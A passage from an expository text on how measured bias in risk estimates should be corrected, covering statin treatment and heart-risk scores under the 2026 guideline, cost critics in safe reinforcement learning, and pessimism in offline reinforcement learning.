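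### How treatment distorts the measurement

To decide whether to prescribe a statin, a doctor needs to know the patient's risk without one. But many of the people researchers follow take statins, which lowers the number of cardiovascular events and makes a correct score look too high.

Suppose a group's untreated risk is 10%, and the score says so. Half the group takes a drug that cuts risk by a quarter. Their risk falls to 7.5%, so 8.75% of the whole group has an event. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.875, and the score looks 14% too high. In general, if a share *u* of the group takes a drug that cuts risk by a fraction *e*, a perfect score has a ratio of

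$$\frac{O}{E}=1-ue$$

If researchers then "correct" the score, doctors will stop prescribing the drug to some of the people it was protecting. This problem gets worse the more closely doctors follow a good score.

This is a good reason to look for the cause of a bias before correcting it. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hospital that recalibrates a cancer model because its pathologists grade tumours unusually. If the pathologists are about to adopt the standard method, the original model will be better, even at that hospital. One possible explanation they cite for the 2013 heart score's bias is that people now eat less salt and trans fat than the participants in the original studies did. A lower score is right for untreated patients too if diet is the cause, but not if statins are.

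Statins alone can't explain the old score's bias. Diao and colleagues (2024) use a trial-based figure of 25% for the reduction in risk from statins. Even if every participant had taken a statin for the whole ten years, the ratio for a perfect score would fall only to 0.75, but Murphy and colleagues found ratios of 0.50 to 0.64. Other treatments, such as blood pressure drugs, could account for some of the remaining difference, but part of the bias is probably real.

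*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct attempt to separate the two explanations. The study followed 193,885 adults in a Californian health system from 2013 to 2023. None had diabetes or a history of cardiovascular disease, and none had received a statin in the previous two years. During follow-up, 6,528 people had an event, and 49% of participants received at least one statin prescription. The table shows outcomes for people with predicted risks between 7.5% and 10%.

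| Score | Average prediction | Observed, everyone | Observed, no statin | Observed, statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old score | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| PREVENT | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |

Across the whole population, the old score predicted almost twice the observed risk, and PREVENT was about right. Among people who received no statin, the old score was about right and PREVENT was much too low. The pattern was similar for people with PREVENT scores between 5% and 7.5%, which averaged 6.1%. The paper reports an observed risk of 8.2% for those who took no statin, but its event counts and confidence interval (8.6% to 9.9%) imply about 9.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the old score better estimates a patient's risk without treatment, and that relying on PREVENT alone could leave people undertreated.

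However, the comparison between the last two columns greatly exaggerates the effect of statins. In the first row, people who took statins had 64% fewer events than people who didn't, compared with a reduction of about 25% in trials. Patients and doctors chose who took the drug, so the two groups differ in other ways. Lee and colleagues also counted patients as exposed if they received a statin at any time before an event or the end of the study. Someone who had a heart attack in the second year, before getting a prescription, therefore counts as unexposed, while someone who stayed well for eight years and then started a statin counts as exposed. This puts early events in the unexposed group and makes its risk look too high.

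A rough alternative is to start from the results for everyone and add back the events that statins probably prevented. About 72% of the people in the first row received a statin. If they had all taken it for ten years and it had cut their risk by 25%, the group's untreated risk would have been

$$\frac{4.5\%}{1-0.72\times0.25}\approx 5.5\%$$

That is still far below the predicted 8.7%. Even if statins cut risk by 40%, the figure would be only 6.3%. The same calculation for PREVENT, with a 25% reduction, gives an untreated risk of 9.9%, against a prediction of 8.6%. These figures probably overcorrect for statin use, since only 11% of the people who received a statin had it for more than 80% of the follow-up. So the old score was probably much too high even for untreated people, and PREVENT is probably slightly too low for them, by perhaps 15% at most in this range. Lee and colleagues are right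 about the direction of PREVENT's error, but their data don't show that the old score was accurate.

Better methods account for treatment when the model is built. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* tested one on nearly 3 million British patients. The method reweights patients to separate the effect of starting a statin from the risk factors that lead doctors to prescribe it. Among patients who never started a statin, a model that ignored later treatment had a calibration intercept of 0.110, so their odds of an event were about 12% higher than it predicted. With the reweighted model, the intercept was 0.003. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* instead adjusts the outcomes, using the 25% reduction from trials to estimate when each statin user would have had an event without the drug. It then compares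 the predictions with those estimates. Both methods depend on assumptions that can't be fully checked against the data, but they estimate the risk without a statin, which is the risk that matters to the doctor.

### Using the old limit with a new score

Suppose the old score's ratio of observed to expected events is 0.6 at every risk level, and ignore the distortion from treatment. With a limit of 7.5% on that score, doctors treated people whose true risk was 4.5% or higher. If they switch to a corrected score and keep the limit at 7.5%, they will treat only people whose true risk is at least 7.5%, which is the same as raising the limit on the old score to 12.5%. Everyone with an old score between 7.5% and 12.5% will lose their recommendation for treatment.

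Whether this is the right outcome depends on why the limit was 7.5%. If the 2013 guideline set 7.5% as the true risk above which a statin is worth taking, the old score was causing overtreatment, and keeping the limit at 7.5% corrects that. If the limit was meant to give statins to the people who scored above 7.5% on the old score, the equivalent limit on the corrected score is 4.5%. The American Heart Association's scientific advisers at first took the former view and said that doctors could use PREVENT within the existing guidelines.

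Diao and colleagues' 2024 study estimated the effects of this by applying both scores to a nationally representative sample of 7,765 adults, keeping all the limits the same. The number of Americans taking statins or recommended to take them would fall by 14.3 million, from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. Over ten years, there would be 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes.

The second figure includes the effect of 2.6 million fewer people qualifying for blood pressure drugs, and the change in statins alone accounts for 77,000 events. Diao and colleagues assumed that only about 40% of people with a recommendation would take a statin, as they do now, so 14.3 million fewer recommendations would mean 5.78 million fewer people on the drug. They then multiplied each person's PREVENT score by 25% to calculate the benefit that person would lose. They also estimated 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes,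 because statins slightly increase the risk of it.

This method assumes that PREVENT is correct. The people who would lose their recommendation had a median risk of 5.3% according to PREVENT and 10.4% according to the old score. If the old score were right about them, the change in statins would cause about 150,000 extra events instead of 77,000. If PREVENT is 15% too low for untreated people, the change would cause about 89,000. So the distortion from treatment affects both the decision to switch scores and the estimate of how many extra events switching would cause.

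### Choosing a limit from the costs of error

The lender set its limit by comparing the loss from a default with the profit on a good loan. For statins, let *B* be the average benefit to a person who would otherwise have an event, and let *C* be the harm to a person who would have stayed well, including side effects, expense and inconvenience. For someone with a true risk of *p*, treatment is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. The limit *t* is the risk at which the two are equal:

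$$\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{C}{B}$$

As Mishra and colleagues note, a limit of 7.5% implies that the benefit is about 12 times the harm. A statin doesn't prevent every event in the people who need it, so *B* is smaller than the full harm of a heart attack. The table applies the 25% reduction to people whose risk is exactly at each of several limits.

| True risk at the limit | Implied ratio of benefit to harm | Events prevented per 1,000 people treated for ten years | People treated for each event prevented |
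|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 7.5 | 133 |
| 4.5% | 21 | 11 | 89 |
| 5% | 19 | 12.5 | 80 |
| 7.5% | 12 | 19 | 53 |
| 12.5% | 7 | 31 | 32 |

Patients at lower risk benefit less from a statin, but the harm to them isn't necessarily smaller. Diao and colleagues (2024) assume that ten years of treatment causes about 10 extra cases of diabetes per 1,000 people. At a risk of 5%, a statin prevents 12.5 heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 people and causes 10 cases of diabetes. At 3%, it causes more cases of diabetes than it prevents heart attacks and strokes. Someone who thinks a stroke is five times as bad as diabetes would still want treatment at 3%, unless the expense, the other side effects and the nuisance of a daily pill matter a great deal. Reasonable people can weigh these things differently, so a panel that chooses a limit should also publish its weights.

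### The 2026 guideline

In March 2026, the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline. It adopted PREVENT and lowered the limits. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the guideline recommends statins from a ten-year risk of 5% and calls them reasonable from 3%, after a discussion between doctor and patient. People aged 30 to 59 with a lower ten-year risk may also qualify if they have high cholesterol or a 30-year risk of at least 10%.

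Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026*, a summary for doctors, lists three reasons for the lower limits. PREVENT's predictions are 40% to 50% lower than the old score's. A limit of 3% on PREVENT selects about as many people for possible treatment as a limit of 5% did on the old score. And in trials, the benefits of statins exceeded the harms at ten-year risks of 3% or more. The first two reasons support keeping the number of patients roughly constant, which makes sense only if the old number was about right. Only the trial evidence bears on whether people at these risks should take a statin.

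If PREVENT's predictions are 40% to 50% lower, the old limit of 7.5% corresponds to between 3.75% and 4.5% on the new score, so a limit of 5% is a modest loosening. In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of changing the score and the limit separately. Switching to PREVENT with the limit still at 7.5% would reduce the number of people on or recommended for statins by 10.4 million. This is less than the 2024 estimate partly because the new guideline also applies the score to people aged 76 to 79, whom the old rules excluded. Lowering the limit to 5% would add back 7.4 million people, for a net reduction of 3.0 million.

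But if the count includes everyone for whom a statin is merely reasonable, the guideline *adds* 20.8 million people. Similarly, one analysis in the American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* found 21.5 million newly eligible people, and the College's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) puts the increase at nearly 25 million. Most of the increase comes from the 30-year rule, which has little to do with correcting the old score's bias because it introduces a different prediction over a much longer period. Diao and colleagues note in their 2026 study that the national survey behind their estimates has no 30-year outcomes, so it can't show whether those predictions are accurate.

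The lower limit also does not remove the differences between groups. The share of people with a firm recommendation fell by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 points among White adults. It fell by 4.0 points among men and rose by 0.6 points among women. Some of this is intentional, since the old score may have overestimated risk more for men. The drop among Black adults is more worrying, because PREVENT seems to underestimate their risk. The American College of Cardiology's *ASCVD Risk Estimates Using the PREVENT Equations* reports that average predictions fell from 10.9% to 5.1% for Black adults, and from 8.0% to 4.3% for everyone. No single limit can correct that difference, as with the lender's two groups of applicants.

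Murphy and colleagues could check the new rules against actual outcomes because their participants joined more than 20 years ago. They compared the old score and its 7.5% limit with PREVENT and the new 5% limit. The share of participants with a recommendation fell from 55.2% to 50.4%. Under the new rules, 506 people lost their recommendation, and 25 of them (4.9%) had an event within ten years. Murphy and colleagues find the small number of events reassuring, but the rate is almost exactly the new limit, and with only 25 events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 7.2%. Some of these people also took statins, so their untreated risk was probably a little higher. The result is compatible with the new rules being right, slightly too strict or slightly too loose.

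The new rules also added 215 people, of whom 12 (5.6%) had an event, close to the 4.9% rate among the people they dropped. The two scores rank patients about equally well, so replacing one with the other mostly swaps people near the limit for others with a similar risk. PREVENT's advantage is that its predicted risks match the rates at which events actually occur, which lets doctors weigh benefits against harms.

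A health system using PREVENT could loosen the constraint four times as much by filling in the optional fields, which are a urine test, a measure of blood sugar and an index of neighbourhood deprivation. Murphy and colleagues used this fuller form for their main results, and the share of people with a recommendation fell by 4.8 percentage points. With the basic form, it fell by only 1.2 points, although both forms were about equally well calibrated.

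### The case for treating fewer people

Someone could accept all of these measurements and still think that 14.3 million fewer recommendations would have been good, because a statin prevents few events in people at low risk but still has side effects. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this argument in their 2024 study, and some medical organisations recommend higher limits partly for this reason. The publisher EBSCO notes that the broader limits of 2026 are based mainly on a large meta-analysis, with no new trials.

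By the study's figures, the 5.78 million people who would stop taking statins would have one extra heart attack or stroke for every 75 people and one fewer case of diabetes for every 100. That is four extra heart attacks or strokes and three fewer cases of diabetes per 300 people, and all 5.78 million would be spared a daily pill for ten years. Most doctors would probably consider that a bad trade, given how cheap and effective statins are. At a risk of 3%, the balance is much closer, and the guideline's advice to discuss the decision with the patient seems sensible. A trial that randomly assigned clinics to different limits would provide more direct evidence than these projections.

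Doctors can also scan people who are about to lose protection for calcium in the arteries of the heart, which detects disease that neither score includes. Murphy and colleagues studied 242 people the new rules had moved into one of the two lowest risk categories despite high calcium levels. Their event rate was 12.0%, more than twice the limit for a firm recommendation. The 2026 guideline suggests a scan when the decision is uncertain, and on this evidence it would be worth offering one to people just below the new limit before stopping or withholding a statin.

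## Checking that a correction survives optimisation

A designer may measure a cost critic's bias on a reinforcement learning agent's past behaviour, but that bias can disappear or change sign once the agent optimises against the corrected critic. The agent compares many possible actions and favours those with high expected reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. Some of these actions are safe, but others pass only because the critic underestimates their cost, and the more actions the agent compares, the more likely it is to find one of these. By contrast, a doctor applies a heart risk score to whichever patients come to the clinic and doesn't search for patients whose scores are too low.

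### Ten actions with the same true cost

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions, each of which really causes 10 units of harm, and the limit is 8. All ten are unsafe. The critic overestimates cost by 3 on average, and its errors vary from action to action with a standard deviation of 2, so its estimates scatter around 13. The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean on average, which gives

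$$13 - 1.54\times 2 \approx 9.92$$

The critic is 3 points too high about a typical action, but almost exactly right about the action with the lowest estimate.

Suppose the designer compares old estimates with old outcomes, finds the 3-point bias and subtracts it. The lowest estimate then averages 6.92, well under the limit. The table shows how this average changes with the number of actions the agent compares, all with a true cost of 10.

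| Actions compared | Average lowest estimate | After subtracting 3 | Chance that an unsafe action passes, before | Chance that an unsafe action passes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 0.6% | 16% |
| 3 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 2% | 40% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 6% | 82% |
| 30 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 17% | 99% |
| 100 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 46% | almost 100% |

The designer's measurement is correct in every row, because the critic overestimates a typical action by 3. But with 100 actions, even the original critic lets an unsafe action through almost half the time. The constraint is therefore already too loose for an agent that searches this widely, even though it looks much too strict on past data.

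This can happen even when the agent isn't looking for the lowest estimate. If it takes the most rewarding action with a corrected estimate below 8, the true cost is still 10, so the estimate is at least 2 points too low.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Write $Q(a)$ for the true cost of an action and $\hat{Q}(a)$ for the critic's estimate after the correction, so that the errors average zero for every action. Then

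$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a \hat{Q}(a)\right] \le \min_a Q(a)$$

To prove this, let $a^*$ be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for $a^*$, which is right on average. The action the agent picks can't have a lower true cost than $a^*$, so the agent should expect its choice to cost at least as much as estimated, and usually more. Correcting the average error doesn't help, since this result holds even when the average error is zero.

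*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where a manager who picks the project with the highest estimated value is disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their figures, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten. With a cost critic, the agent prefers low estimates, so the critic tends to underestimate the cost of the actions the agent picks.

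Researchers in reinforcement learning had found the effect earlier. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that maximise reward using a learned estimate of each action's value. If *n* actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the highest estimate is too high on average by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

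With five actions, that is two thirds of the largest possible error.

The error can also build up over time. A critic usually learns the long-run value of an action from its own estimate for the next step, so an error in that estimate becomes part of the target for the step before. In one of Thrun and Schwartz's robot simulations, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although the largest reward available was 1. Errors in cost can build up in the same way. Suppose choosing the lowest estimate makes the cost 0.1 too low at every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step. The long-run cost estimate is then too low by γ × 0.1/(1 − γ), or about 10 units, which is more than the whole budget in the ten-action example.

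Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation. Suppose the designer believes that true costs vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the same as that of the critic's noise. The best guess for any action is then halfway between its corrected estimate and 10. An estimate of 7 becomes 8.5, and the action no longer passes. This is the same adjustment as correcting a calibration slope of 0.5 in a clinical score, whereas subtracting 3 points corrects only the average. Ben-Haim objects that the designer may have no good source for the prior, which seems especially serious for actions the agent has never tried.

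### Underestimated costs in trained agents

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained an agent with a common method that penalises harm, raising the penalty while estimated harm is over the limit and lowering it while it is under. The agent also reused data from earlier versions of its policy, which reduces the need for new trials, but the data don't quite match its current behaviour. To measure the true harm, the researchers ran the current policy for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted harm. On both tasks shown, the critic's estimates were far too low, and the agent often broke the constraint.

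Wu and colleagues point out that errors in cost do more damage than errors in reward. An agent can choose well with badly wrong reward estimates if it ranks the actions correctly. But it has to compare cost with a fixed budget, so a small error near that budget can make the penalty for harm fall when it should rise.

Old data do not fully explain the underestimation. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025) examined two methods that learn only from the current policy's own data. It estimated the true cost from 1,000 episodes of the current policy and found consistent, significant underestimation across several simulated environments.

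Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found the same pattern in simulated robots that had to reach a target without hitting hazards. They compared the critics' cost predictions with the costs recorded in evaluation runs. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost, and the agents exceeded the limit in both training and testing. Li and colleagues conclude that when harmful events are rare, this underestimation is a bigger obstacle than the way the agent explores.

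None of these experiments took a critic known to overestimate, subtracted the bias and let the agent optimise again. The closest is Wu and colleagues' test of their own remedy, which adds a margin to the critic's estimates. On one example task, the estimates with the margin were clearly higher than the true costs, so a designer who measured the bias would have found the critic too cautious. Removing the margin significantly increased violations across the tests, and on two tasks the agent never settled on a policy that met the constraint.

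### A margin based on disagreement among critics

Wu and colleagues set the size of this margin by training several critics on the same data, each from different random starting values. For each action, they take the average of the critics' estimates and add a multiple *k* of the standard deviation between them:

$$\hat{Q}_{\text{upper}}(a)=\text{mean}(a)+k\cdot\text{sd}(a)$$

Suppose five critics estimate the cost of one action at 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, and the cost of another at 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Both averages are 7. With *k* = 0.5, the score is 7.3 for the first action and 8.4 for the second, whose estimates vary more. Under a limit of 8, only the first action passes, because its estimate is more certain.

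The agent then trains against these higher scores and collects data on the actions it takes. As the data accumulate, the critics' estimates for those actions should converge, which shrinks the margin. Wu and colleagues also changed the training objective so that the policy moves less once it is near a good solution, which concentrates new data where they are needed. In their tests, the disagreement between critics fell towards zero and the overestimated cost gradually approached the true one.

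With this, the designer of the ten-action system can do better than leaving the bias alone. If the disagreement matches the critic's noise, a margin of 1.5 standard deviations is 3 points, so subtracting the 3-point bias and adding the margin changes nothing at first. An unsafe action still has a 6% chance of passing. But 16 times as much data might reduce the noise from 2 points to 0.5, which would cut the margin to 0.75. A safe action with a true cost of 7 would then score 7.75 on average and usually pass, whereas the original critic would score it around 10 and block it. The European bank rules separate corrections from margins for a similar reason.

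Wu and colleagues found that a larger *k* generally reduced harm, but too large a value made the agent earn less. They also tested the method on a real advertising platform, where an automated system bids for slots to meet each advertiser's target return. The test used 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. In the last week, the system missed the target 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and it brought in more than twice as much money as the best of them. The margin therefore reduced violations without an obvious loss of revenue, though it didn't prevent them entirely.

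The method works only if the critics disagree where they are wrong. Critics trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, which makes the margin small where the agent needs a large one. Li and colleagues warn that their critics may agree too much about unfamiliar actions, because training pushes them all in similar directions. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias*, taking the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, because the critics' errors were still correlated. The margin can also be too small when harmful events are rare, as in one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, where the score did not overestimate the cost early in training.

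Designers can also raise the cost of unfamiliar actions directly. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* that agents trained on a fixed dataset often exploit its gaps. To counter this, their method generates examples of unsafe and unfamiliar actions, trains the critic to give them high costs, and lowers the estimated rewards for those actions. It does not rely on disagreement, but it requires a classifier that can recognise the dangerous cases.

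A fixed margin is simpler but may not work as well. *Controlling Underestimation Bias* tested constants of 3, 5 and 15 in place of its own targeted cost increase. The agents performed worse, and broke the constraint more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. One likely reason is that adding the same amount to every action doesn't steer the agent away from the actions whose costs are most uncertain.

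### Correcting the critic with fresh runs

A designer can also measure the bias again after the agent has optimised. In the ten-action example, comparing the original critic's estimate for the chosen action with that action's true cost would show a bias of about −0.1 instead of +3, so there would be nothing to subtract. The designer has to measure the bias on the policy the optimiser chose, using runs that played no part in choosing it.

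*Controlling Underestimation Bias* builds this check into training. Its method, called MICE, works as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy, and the system records the harm that follows.
2. The system compares the critic's estimate with the discounted total of that harm.
3. If the estimate was too high, the system lowers the critic's next training target. If it was too low, the system raises it.

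In symbols, if $Q_n$ is the current estimate, $Q^*$ is the correct value and α is the learning rate, the new target is

$$\text{target}' = \text{target} - \alpha\,(Q_n - Q^*)$$

$Q^*$ is unknown, so MICE uses the recorded harm in its place. It makes the correction by adjusting an extra cost that it adds to situations resembling past accidents. This extra cost can't fall below zero, so the correction can remove caution that MICE added but can't push the critic's estimates below their ordinary level. That limit helps guard against overcorrection. Less reassuringly, the formula also shrinks the extra cost as the number of updates grows, whether or not the critic still underestimates harm.

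Working in simulation, where an accident does no real harm, the researchers checked MICE against another 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Its bias approached zero. Agents trained with MICE broke the constraint much less often than agents trained with other methods, and earned similar or higher rewards.

Testing a policy with fresh runs outside a simulator can cause real harm. Suppose the chosen policy causes a true average of 10 units of harm per run against a budget of 8, with a standard deviation of 20 between runs. After 100 runs, the standard error is 2, as large as the excess the designer is trying to detect. After 1,000 runs, it is about 0.6, small enough to detect the excess, but those runs will have caused about 10,000 units of harm, 2,000 more than the budget allows.

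The driving experiments by Li and colleagues show how large this problem could be. They trained simulated cars with COX-Q, a new method that combines more cautious cost estimates with limits on risky exploration. The table compares COX-Q with CAL, the full method from Wu and colleagues. The unsafe events are collisions and departures from the road.

| Scenario | Collisions in 2,000 test drives, CAL | Collisions in 2,000 test drives, COX-Q | Unsafe events in training, CAL | Unsafe events in training, COX-Q |
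|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 99 | 1,544 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | 23 | 12 | 739 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 36 | 21 | 1,675 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had roughly half as many collisions in testing, but more unsafe events in training. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Even so, nobody could put a real car through more than a thousand unsafe events to correct its critic. Avoiding collisions is also not enough, since a third method had only 97 collisions in the overtaking scenario but failed to finish in time in 887 of the 2,000 drives.

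*Controlling Underestimation Bias* acknowledges that unsafe experience is too expensive to collect in fields such as driving, and suggests using existing data, adjusted for differences in behaviour. This reduces the harm but brings back the original problem, because existing data describe what earlier policies did. Conformal methods, which use labelled cases to set a limit, have the same problem when a policy changes.

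A less demanding but partial check is to score the chosen action with another critic that had no role in choosing it. Double Q-learning uses this idea for rewards, where *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) reports that overestimation is still pervasive. In the ten-action example, a separate critic with the same bias but independent errors would score the chosen action at 13 on average. Subtracting the bias of 3 gives the correct answer, 10, and the action passes the limit 16% of the time instead of 82%. The improvement depends on the errors being independent, so designers should train the checking critic on separate data where they can.

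### When the measured bias is safe to subtract

A score needs an extra margin when an agent uses it to choose actions. Correcting a cost critic can still be right, but the margin needed depends on how much the critic's errors differ between the available actions and how freely the agent can choose among them.

If the error is the same for every action, the designer can subtract it. Suppose the critic in the example scored all ten actions at 13. The lowest estimate would also be 13, and the correction would reduce it to 10 however hard the agent searched. But if only three quarters of the variance in the critic's errors were common to all ten actions, the lowest corrected estimate would average 8.5, instead of 6.9 as in the example. A designer should therefore measure how the bias varies between actions as well as its average. A software fault that counts every accident twice is a much better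 candidate for a simple correction than a critic that has learned from sparse data.

Large differences in true cost also help, because noise is then less likely to change which action has the lowest estimate. Thrun and Schwartz expected the effect to be small in games with only a few good moves and large in navigation, where many small movements are almost equally good. However, the effect fades more slowly with increasing differences than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, they originally calculated an expected disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations, but their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised this to 0.54. For a spacing of two standard deviations, the correction raised the figure from 0.05 to 0.21.

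The correction may also hold when optimisation is weak. A bank that applies a corrected score to each applicant doesn't search through thousands of possible applicants for one whose risk the model underestimates, although applicants who learn how the score works might search for ways to exploit it. Designers can also restrict an agent to policies that resemble its past behaviour. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that the true cost of such a policy can exceed the old policy's true cost by only a limited amount. If the old policy was safe by a wide margin, the new policy's safety depends less on the critic being right.

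But the guarantee can be very weak over long periods. The permitted increase in harm grows with the square root of the KL divergence between the policies and with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum harm of 1 unit per step, the total discounted harm can never exceed 100 units. Yet even ignoring one term in the formula, the divergence would have to be below about 5 billionths to guarantee an increase of less than 1 unit. Staying close to past behaviour is probably much safer in practice than this bound implies, but a designer who relies on it still needs to measure the harm that the new policy causes.

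## Tuning pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

A designer can check a corrected cost critic by running the new policy and recording the harm. In some fields, though, the first run would already involve real patients or customers. Offline reinforcement learning postpones that run by training the agent only on past records. Designers lower the estimated value of any action with few records, so that the agent avoids actions whose effects are uncertain. Researchers call this pessimism. Too much pessimism makes the agent mostly repeat what people did before, so designers often want to reduce it, but until the agent is deployed they lack the data that would show whether the caution was necessary.

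### Why rarely tried actions look too good

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, say that clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education need offline learning because it is hard to build an accurate simulator of the people involved.

Suppose a hospital has given treatment A to 1,000 patients, whose recovery scores averaged 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and treatment B to only 10 patients, who averaged 0.75. An agent that maximises the average will give B to everyone. But the ten patients could easily have done well by luck. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average has a standard error of about 0.13.

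This problem gets worse as the number of rarely used treatments grows, for the same reason that an agent searching many actions finds one whose cost the critic underestimates. If the hospital had tried 30 other treatments on ten patients each, and all were exactly as good as A, the best-looking one would average about 0.86. An agent that could experiment would discover the mistake by using that treatment and seeing the results, but an offline agent can't.

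### Subtracting a penalty for thin data

Pessimistic value iteration deals with this by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as records accumulate. The agent computes the value of action *a* in situation *s* as

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\hat V(s')\big]-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},\qquad \hat V(s)=\max_a \hat Q(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the average recorded reward, γ is the discount factor, $\hat V(s')$ is the value of the next situation, and *n* is the number of times the action appears in the records. The weight β sets how strong the pessimism is. The agent repeats this calculation, called a backup, until the values settle.

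The penalties add up over successive steps, just as a critic's errors do. With β at 0.5 and 100 records of every action, the penalty is 0.05 per step, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it lowers the long-run value by 5. A weight that suits a single decision can therefore be far too cautious for a long sequence.

The hospital makes only one decision per patient, so the formula reduces to the average score minus the penalty. A and B come out equal when

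$$0.60-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1000}}=0.75-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{10}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta\approx 0.53$$

Above 0.53 the agent chooses A, and below it the agent chooses B. The table shows four ways of setting the weight.

| How the designer sets β | β | Penalised value of A | Penalised value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pessimism | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |
| One-sided 90% margin | 0.51 | 0.584 | 0.589 | B |
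| One-sided 95% margin | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 | A |
| Bound that holds for any scores between 0 and 1, with a 5% error rate | 1.36 | 0.56 | 0.32 | A |

The records can't show which row is right, because all four rows use the same averages, counts and spread of scores. If the hospital knows nothing else about B, there is roughly an 88% chance that B is better than A. That is a good reason to choose B if the hospital only wants the best average outcome, but not if it needs 95% confidence that patients will do no worse than they do now. The choice also depends on how well similar treatments have worked and how long the hospital will keep using the policy, neither of which is in the data.

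The penalty is a margin, much like the one European banks must add for having limited data. Penalised values should be too low on average, so finding that they are is not a reason to remove the penalty. More records of B would justify a smaller penalty, and the formula already reduces it as records accumulate. After 1,000 trials of B, the penalty at a weight of 0.53 would fall from 0.17 to 0.02.

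### Conservative Q-learning

Counting records works only when the same situation occurs repeatedly. A robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice, so *n* would nearly always be 0 or 1. Conservative Q-learning avoids counting by training a neural network to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

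The first term lowers the values of actions that the current policy π prefers and raises the values of actions in the dataset *D*. The second term fits the values to the data in the usual way. The weight α sets the balance between the two.

For a single decision and a fixed policy, setting the derivative to zero gives the result exactly. If the policy picks an action with probability π(*a*) and the action makes up a share μ(*a*) of the records, then

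$$Q(a)=\text{target}(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right)$$

B makes up about 1% of the hospital's records. If the current policy picks it half the time, the ratio is about 50, and any α above 0.003 puts A ahead.

This penalty depends on an action's share of the records, whereas the penalty in pessimistic value iteration depends on the count. Suppose the hospital had 100 times as many records of each treatment, with the same averages. The choice would then flip at a β of 5.3 instead of 0.53, so most reasonable weights would lead to choosing B. The critical value of α would still be 0.003. A designer who keeps α fixed as the dataset grows therefore stays as cautious as before, even though the extra evidence no longer justifies it.

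### Choosing the weight without live trials

In ordinary machine learning, a designer would try several weights and keep the one that does best on held-out data. The equivalent in offline reinforcement learning is off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy to estimate how well another would do.

This doesn't help the hospital. The off-policy estimate for "always give B" is the average of B's ten scores, 0.75, so a designer who compares weights by estimated reward will always choose one low enough to select B. Holding out some of the ten patients only makes the estimate noisier.

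Longer sequences add another problem. The simplest method, importance sampling, reweights each recorded sequence by how much likelier the new policy is to produce it:

$$w=\frac{\pi(a_1|s_1)}{\mu(a_1|s_1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{\pi(a_H|s_H)}{\mu(a_H|s_H)}$$

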